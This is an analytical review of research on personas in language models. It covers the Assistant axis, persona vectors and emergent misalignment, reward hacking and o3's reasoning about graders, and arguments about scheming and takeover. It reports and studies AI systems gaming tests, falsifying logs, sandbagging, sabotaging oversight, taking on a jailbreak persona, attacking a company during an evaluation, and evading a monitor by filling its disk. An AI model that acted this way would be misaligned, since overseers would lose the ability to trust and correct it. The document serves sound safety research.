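An observer can describe almost any consistent behaviour as a character, including the excuse-making that Howe and Carroll trained into Llama. The claim that a model still plays a character from its training text is easier to test if researchers can find that character inside the network, alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. They have done this for the Assistant, for single traits such as sycophancy and for a kind of villain, although mostly in non-reasoning models.

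### The Assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* maps the characters that three open models can play: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers drew up 275 roles, including consultant, pirate and ghost, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work. While each model answered in each role, the researchers recorded its activations, which are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They discarded answers that had not taken on the role and averaged the activations over the rest. They also recorded answers that each model gave as itself, and took the difference:

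Assistant axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations when fully in a role.

A separate analysis suggests that this direction is not just a product of the formula. The researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. This direction aligned fairly well with the Assistant axis. But the directions that separate roles explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across ordinary conversations. Much of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording of each answer.

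Steering means adding a multiple of the axis to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When they steered it further, it took on the persona of C-17, who prays to the god of the code.

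Steering towards the Assistant, by contrast, considerably reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned the models a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without the character. A gentler method, which corrects the activations only when they fall below a threshold on the axis, cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

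The researchers tested whether the axis predates post-training by extracting it from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the base models. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" that didn't describe the speaker. When steered towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. The axis therefore represented something like a helpful professional before post-training, which presumably added the idea of being an AI.

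Another of their results is less convincing. When Gemma's base model processed role-play answers written by the post-trained version, the two models showed nearly the same main directions of variation. That similarity may come from the text itself, since both models processed the same answers, and those written as a pirate use different words from those written as a consultant.

Post-training keeps these models only loosely tied to the Assistant character. In simulated conversations they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but moved away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature. In one conversation, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality but "touching the edges of something real". This behaviour is dangerous, but it is also recognisably that of a guru. The models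 had shifted from the Assistant to another sort of character, which is the kind of failure the persona selection model predicts.

### Persona vectors and the toxic persona

Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for single traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and called them persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of responses. Adding it while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

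Marks and colleagues point out that instructions, examples in a prompt and training data all act on the same vectors. So a model that has become more sycophantic through training internally resembles one prompted to play a sycophant. The vector for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text that contains examples of them.

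The most detailed causal evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in GPT-4o in 2025. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After learning to give bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank.

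To look for the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's base model and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features they selected 1,000 candidates, mainly by how much their activity had risen, and steered the model with each. Ten features affected misalignment most, and the strongest was one they named the toxic persona.

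OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, includes some of the passages that activate this feature most strongly. They are mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a German airman joking about attacks on civilians and a schemer in a piece of fan fiction. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers. Weakening it suppressed misalignment almost completely in the model fine-tuned on insecure code and less fully in the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

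The result does not seem to be limited to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four open models. They could raise misalignment to as much as 62 per cent, or bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

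Both the steering and the document search support the idea that models reuse characters from pretraining. But Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it was better suited to finding features from pretraining than any created by fine-tuning.

### How much of this comes from reasoning models

Little of this evidence comes from models that have had outcome-based reinforcement learning. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and Chen and colleagues used ordinary conversational models. *The Assistant Axis* describes all three of its main models as lacking reasoning training, but this seems to be wrong for Qwen 3 32B, which received reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards according to *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026). If so, the axis exists in at least one model with this training, though *The Assistant Axis* tested that model with thinking switched off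 and did not compare it with an earlier checkpoint.

Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Another language model graded its answers, rewarding insecure code or inaccurate advice in some runs and good answers in others. Rewarding bad answers caused emergent misalignment, more strongly in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In its chains of thought, the model sometimes named a new role for itself, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a rule-breaking character from well-known ChatGPT prompts.

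This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can select a character. The reward was a single number, with no words to imitate, so the "bad boy" character must have come from something the model had already learned. The main limitation is that these runs rewarded mistakes, whereas ordinary outcome-based training rewards correct results. Rewards that favour bad conduct may be uncommon in practice.

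Marks and colleagues also collect human-like slips by reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and to have miscopied a number from the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Rewarding correct outcomes does not encourage panic, especially if panic makes the model play worse, so the likeliest source is text about people. The claim about running code is weaker evidence because a grader that could not check it might have rewarded it, although that would not explain why the model chose a laptop.

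These examples show that human characters can still influence a model after heavy reinforcement learning. They do not show how often this happens, because they are not a random sample.

### When training rewards cheating

Anthropic studied a more realistic kind of bad reward in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. A model that learned to cheat this way also began behaving badly in other situations. The bad behaviour spread less when the researchers presented the cheating as permitted.

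This remedy is called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praising a child for real bullying teaches the child to be a bully.

The earlier reasoning about evidence shows why permission should matter. Suppose a model gives 99 per cent weight to an honest character and 1 per cent to a cheat. The honest character exploits a flaw 1 per cent of the time, and the cheat does so half the time. After one rewarded exploit, the cheat's weight rises to about 34 per cent. If the prompt allows the exploit, the cheat's weight stays at 1 per cent because both characters are then equally likely to use it. The same is true when a user asks for insecure code.

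The effect of giving the model permission to cheat is better evidence for persona selection than the spread of misconduct alone. Persona selection gives a reason for the model's conduct elsewhere to depend on how a prompt described the cheating. If training simply strengthened whatever earned the reward, the model would learn to cheat with or without permission, and there would be no obvious reason for its conduct elsewhere to depend on that description.

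Inoculation prompting may be a less complete remedy than it seems. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave a model with emergent misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. If this is part of how inoculation prompting works, the model would still misbehave under some prompts, and a test without those triggers would miss it.

Cheating does not always make a model broadly malicious. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight when they studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment. A defender of persona selection can reasonably say that training had selected a character who cheats and lies to its overseers rather than one who wants to harm people, but the theory did not predict which of the two would appear.

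### Reasoning about grading in o3

The March 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that traced o3's changing vocabulary also measured how often the model reasoned about tests and grading during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers ran the checkpoints on alignment tests, which give a model some incentive to misbehave. The share of attempts in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no alignment tasks. On tests of ability, the figure stayed at zero. But o3 became more likely on both kinds of test to engage in a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt.

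Longer chains of thought do not explain the increase. In one test, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning barely changed. The model seems to have become more inclined to think about tests, but it did not get significantly better at telling them from real use when researchers asked it directly.

The habit depended on the stated consequences of the model's score. In another test, the prompt said that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent the model's deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Awareness of being tested rose during training in this version, but not in an otherwise identical version where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment.

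OpenAI found no case in which o3 took on a misaligned persona like the "bad boy" in o3-mini. It also ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's reward-hacking study and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning in them. However, o3 misbehaved often from the beginning in many of the alignment tests, and in the test that OpenAI describes most fully, the rate ended close to where it had started. The chains of thought did not make clear why the model misbehaved.

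A person who keeps thinking about the examiner is a familiar character, so the persona view can describe o3's behaviour. The opposing view better explains why the behaviour grew. Working out what a grader will accept often helps a model earn reward, whatever the task, and OpenAI expects that heavy training of capable models may generally select for it. In some passages o3 wrote about maximising its reward or wanting to pass, but OpenAI cautions that it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning reflects an aim in itself or a means to something else.

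The later safety training had uneven effects:

| Alignment test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
| An impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |

Emergent misalignment was much easier to remove than metagaming. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned model back to 0 per cent misalignment. If that misalignment was a selected character, a little contrary evidence was enough to deselect it. Metagaming persisted through much more training, which is more like what we would expect from a generally useful habit of thought. The models and tests differ, though, so this contrast is only suggestive.

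Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. That sample included other models, so the figure can't show whether metagaming had declined in o3.

### Why the two results are compatible

The most important difference between the studies is how often cheating earned a reward.

| | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
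|---|---|---|
| Successful cheating in training | The model learned to do it | Very rare |
| What became more common | Bad conduct in other situations | Reasoning about grading and oversight |
| Misaligned persona | Signs of a broadly worse character | None found |
| Effect of permitting the cheating | Less spread of bad conduct | Not tested |

In the example with two characters, a rewarded exploit is strong evidence for the cheat. But either character might write a correct solution, even after wondering how the grader worked, so rewarding one would leave the cheat's weight near 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning also strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including the thoughts about the grader, so those thoughts could become more common even if the character stays just as honest.

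On this explanation, persona selection correctly predicts that the bad character appears in Anthropic's experiment and not in o3. It does not predict the growth of metagaming, which is easier to explain by what helps a model earn rewards.

The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the studies used different models, tasks and training recipes. The experiments with o3-mini count against one alternative, that OpenAI's reasoning models are resistant to taking on bad personas. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, using flawed checking programs for some copies and repaired versions for others. If misbehavior in unrelated situations depends on successful cheating, only the copies trained with the flawed programs should develop it, though both groups might reason more about grading.

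Researchers could also look for the toxic persona feature at each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes revealed misalignment before their ordinary tests did, so the absence of a villainous persona from o3's activations would be stronger evidence than its absence from o3's answers is.

### Playing an assigned character

Reinforcement learning might also affect the range of characters that a model can play. Oh and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They then measured two things. One was how consistently each copy stayed in a role, using a test called PersonaGym. The other was how much its accuracy on mathematics depended on the role it had been given, which they calculated as

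persona stability = accuracy with the worst persona ÷ accuracy with the best persona.

A model that scores 30 per cent as a carpenter and 40 per cent as a mathematician would have a stability of 0.75. The results on MATH500, a harder set of problems than the training set, were as follows:

| Training | Consistency in a role | Persona stability on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 3.19 | 0.619 |
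| Imitating worked solutions | 2.53 | 0.805 |
| Verifiable rewards | 3.06 | 0.675 |
| Verifiable rewards, with personas in the prompts | 3.41 | 0.818 |

Training with verifiable rewards made the model slightly worse at staying in character. Its consistency fell by 0.13, compared with 0.66 when it was trained to imitate worked solutions, though Oh and colleagues give no margin of error for the smaller drop. For the fourth version, PerMix-RLVR, they assigned a random persona to each training problem but still rewarded only correct answers, and consistency rose above its starting level. Rewarding outcomes therefore doesn't have to reduce consistency, and the loss may come from training the model in only its default style.

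Oh and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which every answer has a style, and some styles lead to correct answers more often than others. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the share of each style follows the rule

new share ∝ old share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × chance of a correct answer in that style].

Suppose a model writes half its answers like a teacher, and 60 per cent of those are correct, and half like a young child, and 20 per cent of those are correct. At β = 0.25, the teacher's style ends up about 2.8 times as common as the child's. The ratio cannot exceed 3 to 1 at any β, because under this rule one style's frequency relative to another's never grows by more than the ratio of their accuracies. A style that never gave correct answers would nearly disappear at a small β. Real training can go further than this optimum. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments,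 small models stopped using all but one format.

Oh and colleagues also asked a judge which of two finished models sounded more like a kindergartener when told to be one. The judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the much larger Qwen 3 32B in 50.2 per cent of comparisons and Qwen in about 33 per cent, with the rest tied. The researchers present this as a sign that verifiable rewards weaken role-play, but the models come from different developers and differ in almost every other way, so the controlled experiment is much better evidence.

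Even a clear loss of role-playing ability would be hard to interpret. A model that plays a child less readily may have become less like any of the characters in its training text, or it may have become more consistently like one of them. The steering results show how the second could happen, since models closer to the Assistant end of the axis were less likely to take on other characters.

### A coin toss in the user's turn

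The coin-flip experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the result of a toss that would decide its next task, raises another possibility, that the Assistant's preferences may affect text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues built the 50 versions of the user's message by pairing each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes, and assigning heads to the liked task in one version and the disliked task in another. Across the set, the post-trained model strongly favoured the results that led to tasks it likes, whereas its base model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

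The main views of where a model's aims lie explain this differently:

| View | Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters that the network simulates | Simulated users and strangers share the Assistant's tastes in general |
| Router | A simple mechanism chooses a user or a course of events that leads to preferred tasks | The bias appears in familiar formats and fades in unfamiliar ones |
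| Shoggoth | The network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's | The bias appears wherever the network's output could affect what happens to it |

Marks and colleagues give the first and third explanations. They do not apply the router view to this experiment, but their description of a router suggests the second. They expect a router to be crude and to generalise poorly to situations unlike those in training. Post-training teaches a model to write the Assistant's turns, and they describe continuing a user's turn as very unlike that training. The strength of the bias in user turns is therefore some evidence against a crude router, but not against a more capable one.

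They also suggest that the network may have learned to predict stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like. This explanation doesn't require a hidden agent, because the network would predict those outcomes as typical of such stories, much as a reader of light comedies expects the wedding to go ahead.

The operating system view allows a still simpler explanation, which is that post-training may have given the network a general tendency to avoid text that leads towards serious harm, whoever is speaking. In the example Marks and colleagues describe, the disliked task was a request for help with a mass poisoning, so this tendency would favour the harmless task even if the network had no preference about what the Assistant does. They observed something similar outside conversations, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not continue a document containing extremely dangerous instructions.

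Researchers could test this by having the coin choose between two harmless tasks, one that the model likes and one that it finds dull. The coin should then be fair if the bias comes from a filter against harm, but still biased if it comes from leaked preferences or the network's own aims. Researchers could also have the coin choose a task for somebody else. If the bias remained, the network would probably be applying the Assistant's preferences to the whole scene. If it disappeared, the preference would seem to be about the model's own work.

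The experiment also does not show which part of post-training caused the bias. It compares a base model with a finished one, and Anthropic's training in between included both reinforcement learning and efforts to shape Claude's character. Running the same 50 messages on checkpoints from before and after outcome-based training would show whether that stage contributed.

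## Using human psychology to predict future agents

Most of what people know about predicting behaviour concerns other people. If reasoning models still draw on characters from human text, some of that knowledge should apply to the agents that developers build from these models. How much applies depends on what a forecaster wants to predict.

### Expression, generalisation and aims

The least demanding use of human psychology is to predict how an agent will express itself. Marks and colleagues collected two examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. A forecaster who pictured a human shopkeeper might have expected a slip like the second, but one who considered only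 the task of selling snacks would have had no reason to.

A forecast like this depends only on the model's wording staying close to human writing. But it is little help in predicting conduct, since we can't infer from the blazer what prices the agent will set. Written reasoning may also become less informative over time. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought, partly because newer models are much more capable even without written reasoning.

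A more ambitious use of human psychology is to predict how training will generalise, by treating each rewarded answer as evidence about the Assistant's character. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. People who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, so the names and the outdated count tend to appear together in text.

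Using human psychology to predict future agents depends on the associations between traits that the base model learned. It doesn't require the model to reason in readable English or share human biases. The associations don't have to be true of real people either, because a model learns them from novels and online arguments as well as from accurate descriptions. A well-read novelist might therefore make better predictions than an experimental psychologist. This use also has the strongest evidence of the three, because the learned associations account for both emergent misalignment and the effect of inoculation prompting.

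The most ambitious use of human psychology is to predict what an agent will aim at in situations that no person has faced. An agent might have to design its own successor, or coordinate with a thousand copies of itself. A founder choosing an heir roughly parallels the first case, but the founder can't rewrite the heir's values. These predictions depend on the agent's motives resembling human ones. They also depend on those motives extending to new situations as human motives would, which nobody can check against human data.

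The relevant character may also be an AI rather than a human. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal it should not reveal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this answer. The model apparently drew on stories about AIs when asked about an AI's aims.

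The four senses of drift would affect these uses differently:

| If only this drifts | Predicting expression | Predicting generalisation | Predicting aims in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Less accurate about style | Still works if training only selected among known characters | Still works on the same condition |
| Language of reasoning | Fails for the chain of thought | Still works | Harder to check |
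| Biases and choices | Still works | Works if traits still go together | Doubtful |
| Persona | May still work on the surface | Fails | Fails |

These entries follow from what each use requires, and researchers have not tested them as a set. The last row is the most worrying because an agent could keep sounding like a considerate colleague after its aims had changed, which would encourage people to trust forecasts that no longer worked. The differences between models and people in economic games and political experiments belong in the third row. They give reason to distrust detailed forecasts of an agent's choices, but they do not show that its traits no longer go together in familiar ways.

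### Asking what training would have rewarded

A rival method is to work out which motives would have done well in the training process. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes one version, based on "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside a model drives its behaviour, such as a wish to help or a habit of flattering the user. Training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded actions, so the patterns most likely to control a finished agent are those that did most, through the actions they caused in training, to preserve their own influence.

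The method places possible motives along a chain of causes. An action may pass the tests, passing the tests brings reward, reward strengthens the pattern behind the action, and a strengthened pattern has influence once people use the model. Influence can then bring long-term power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that would all do as well as possible in training:

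| Family | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence after training, for its own sake |
| Schemers | Some other long-term goal, for which influence after training is a means |
| Kludges | A patchwork of things that tend to earn reward, such as hard-coding the answers to tests |

Members of all three families behave almost identically in training, so reward can't determine which of them emerges. Redwood Research attributes the outcome to "implicit priors", the other properties that make a motive more or less likely to form. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training has more occasions to strengthen it. A schemer also needs a step of reasoning that checks whether earning reward still serves its long-term goal. During training the answer is always yes, so the step never changes the schemer's behavior and may disappear,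 which would leave a fitness-seeker.

Neither piece gives a formula for this, but the earlier rule for two methods under a KL penalty also applies to motives. As before, a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose a conscientious helper gets slightly less than the maximum reward because it does not exploit flaws in the grading, while a kludge and a reward-seeker both get the maximum.

| Motive | Average reward | Weight before | After, β = 0.05 | After, β = 0.01 |
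|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious helper | 0.90 | 90% | 55% | 0.04% |
| Kludge | 1.00 | 9.9% | 45% | 99% |
| Reward-seeker | 1.00 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

Human psychology informs the starting weights in this calculation. A base model's training text describes many conscientious people and many who cut corners, so both start with a substantial weight. These starting weights have a large effect on the result when the penalty is strong. Under a weak penalty, the conscientious helper's weight falls almost to zero, but the starting weights still keep the kludge 99 times as common as the reward-seeker. Inoculation prompting would change the first row, because a prompt that permitted the exploits would let the helper use them and earn 1.00 too. All three weights would then stay where they started.

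This interpretation gives human text a larger role than Redwood Research does, since the priors Redwood discusses are mostly about simplicity. The rule also assumes that every motive exists before training. In Kokotajlo's forecast, a new motive forms during training when a means to being helpful becomes an end in itself, and it is hard to say what weight such a motive starts with.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a larger gap in the model, which leaves out what an agent concludes when it reflects on its own motives. Such reflection "might be the dominant cause of AI motivations". The paper also predicts that agents' motives will change while people are using them, particularly once agents have better memory and communicate more with each other. Much of what people want today comes from their culture and was not selected for in their distant ancestors.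 If agents develop something like a culture, a record of what training rewarded will become less useful for predicting them, and studies of human groups might become more useful.

### An agent with an impossible task

To see how the methods differ in practice, suppose a programming agent must make twelve tests pass, but two of them conflict. When the input is blank, one requires the program to return an empty list and the other requires an error message, so no honest fix can pass both. The grader runs the tests and returns 1 if all twelve pass and 0 otherwise.

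A forecaster using psychology asks what kind of character the agent is. A conscientious contractor would check the tests again and then tell the client about the conflict. A student desperate for marks might write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. To decide which the agent more closely resembles, the forecaster would consider how it behaved in other situations and what its training implied about its character. If training had rewarded unauthorised exploits, the forecaster would expect cheating here and worse conduct elsewhere. The method also predicts some expressions of frustration, but it is little help in estimating how often the agent will cheat.

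A forecaster using the selection method asks what happened when the agent met such problems in training. Suppose seven of eight attempts in a group report the conflict and one rigs the result. Under GRPO, the rigged attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest report gets −0.38. If all eight attempts report the conflict, the group provides no signal. On an impossible problem, this reward can therefore discourage honest reports but never encourage them. The forecaster predicts cheating if training contained many such problems and flaws the model could find.

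That forecast would reverse if the developer had removed the impossible problems or rewarded accurate reports of them. The selection method therefore requires detailed knowledge of the training data and the graders. Outsiders seldom have this knowledge, and developers may not have it either, since they don't include impossible problems on purpose. A psychological forecast requires less inside information, because anyone can talk to the agent and watch how it behaves.

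Both methods could predict cheating in this case, so observing it would not favour either. Changing how the agent is graded would be more informative:

| Motive | A grader checks the work | The agent believes nobody will grade it | Researchers offer control over its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious character | Reports the conflict | Reports the conflict | Declines, or asks why |
| Character who cuts corners | Rigs the result if it expects to get away with it | Does less work and may claim success | Unclear |
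| Reward-seeker | Rigs the result | Unclear, but may act as if a grader were there | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Kludge | Rigs the result | Rigs the result out of habit | Unclear |
| Schemer | Does whatever keeps it in use | Does whatever serves its long-term goal | Declines, to avoid discovery |

The last column is based on what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which researchers truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept even if it knows that developers may then refuse to release it. But it may not believe the offer. Training models to pass the test could also teach them to distrust such offers, or produce schemers, which pass anyway.

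In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, many of them with impossible tasks, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the scorer worked. A reward-seeker would want to know this because the scorer determines its reward, but a human candidate with an unanswerable exam question might also wonder how the examiners would mark it. Reward-seeking and human psychology can therefore each explain the finding afterwards.

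The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, which is the subject of the selection method. The agents were also in contact with one another, so they cannot be counted as hundreds of independent cases. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the agents' transcripts and found that these systems often uncritically adopted the agent's point of view, which especially weakens a conclusion about motives.

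*From personas to intentions* points out that current research on personas mostly catalogues what models do, which cannot separate motives that produce the same behaviour under familiar conditions. It recommends looking inside the model and changing its situation so that different motives lead to different behaviour. For the impossible task, researchers could tell some copies of an agent exactly how the scorer works. An agent that was only anxious about an unfair test might then report the conflict, whereas a reward-seeker would use the information to cheat more effectively.

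### A prior that is becoming less human

Both methods require knowing what the model was like before reinforcement learning, and that starting point is changing. People have posted a lot of chatbot output online, and developers collect it along with other web text, as DeepSeek did. Developers also deliberately add model-written text in mid-training. The share of model-written text in a typical new training collection is unclear but likely growing.

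A model can therefore stay close to its base while its base moves away from human text. Suppose 1 per cent of a new base model's training text was reasoning like o3's, which uses "overshadow" heavily, and the rest was human. By the earlier word counts, the new model would learn to write "overshadow" up to 600 times as often as people do. If reinforcement learning then left that rate unchanged, a checkpoint comparison would correctly show no drift in the word's use, despite the large difference from human text.

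Researchers who want to measure how human a model is will need a fixed reference point, such as a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common. Distance from the latest base model instead measures how much reinforcement learning changed the model.

Text about AI may affect how a model behaves, even when people wrote it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

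*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested on a larger scale whether descriptions of AI in pretraining data have the same effect. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model had ordinary data. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent extra, made up of model-written documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

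They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. The misaligned option was always tempting for an agent with almost any goal, for instance because it let the agent avoid shutdown or gain resources. The model-written documents covered scenarios like those in one set of questions, drawn from articles and similar sources, but not those in a second set, drawn from textbooks.

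| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is the most impressive result, because the added documents did not cover those questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so they may share cues to the better answer. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is more mixed. Removing discussion of AI helped on both sets, but adding examples of bad AI made no difference on the textbook questions.

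The effects partly survived later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then tested them again on the article questions with a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a forecaster would predict by assuming that models become like the AI described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour early on may make it easier for later training to target.

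Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1 per cent of base-model training worked almost as well as spreading about ten times as many across the whole of it. The final misalignment rates were 15.2 per cent with the late addition and 13.2 per cent with examples throughout. This suggests that a small amount of text added late can strongly influence the model's character at the start of reinforcement learning.

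None of these models was trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would persist after it. The models were also small, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. Still, the best-behaved model was trained on billions of tokens of fiction and made-up news and research about AI, all generated by other models, which casts some doubt on the idea that a less human prior must be a worse one.

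### How human-like safe motives need to be

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the starkest case for worrying about alien motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith reconstructs its central argument as follows. Current methods will produce AI systems with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The world such a system would most want is worthless by human standards. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so building one would be catastrophic.

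Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, has some doubts about the premise that the drives will be strange. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes, but a language model learns human concepts such as honesty early in training, so those concepts can shape its motives. He also argues that if Sydney's behaviour counts as evidence that alignment is hard, the scarcity of similar cases since then should count as evidence that it is easier. But he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very alien if people understood them properly, and says that o3's published reasoning gives him that impression.

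His main reply is that the argument sets the wrong standard. An AI that was going to reshape the world without accepting correction would need almost exactly the right values, and slightly flawed human values would fail that test too. His more modest goal is an AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue behaviour, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown. Its reasons can differ from human ones as long as they lead it to refuse whenever it meets a real opportunity to go rogue. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which may be reliable enough for ordinary use even though doctored pictures cause it to make mistakes no person would.

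Suppose two agents both refuse to switch off the software that monitors them. One refuses because it plays a trustworthy employee, the other because training left it with an odd aversion to any command that contains the monitor's name. Both are safe as long as such a command is the only way to switch the monitor off. Now suppose a long task would go faster without monitoring, and the agents could also stop the monitor by filling up the disk it writes to. The second agent's aversion would not apply to filling the disk, but a trustworthy employee would see that this amounts to switching the monitor off.

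Carlsmith accepts that an agent that wants some long-term result may find the nearest strategy its scruples do not block, and that strange scruples make these gaps harder for people to predict. Pachocki gives the example of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Carlsmith concludes that relying on alien drives to stop a system smarter than people from seeking power would be extremely dangerous and should be a temporary measure at most.

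Yudkowsky and Soares dispute both parts of his case. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on their book's website, argues that being one person takes different machinery than predicting many. A detective can work out where a burglar will strike next without wanting to steal anything. Learning to predict honest people would likewise teach a model what honesty is without committing it to being honest. According to Carlsmith, they agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term target than one with perfect values. He says they expect attempts to build one to fail too, because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to resist correction.

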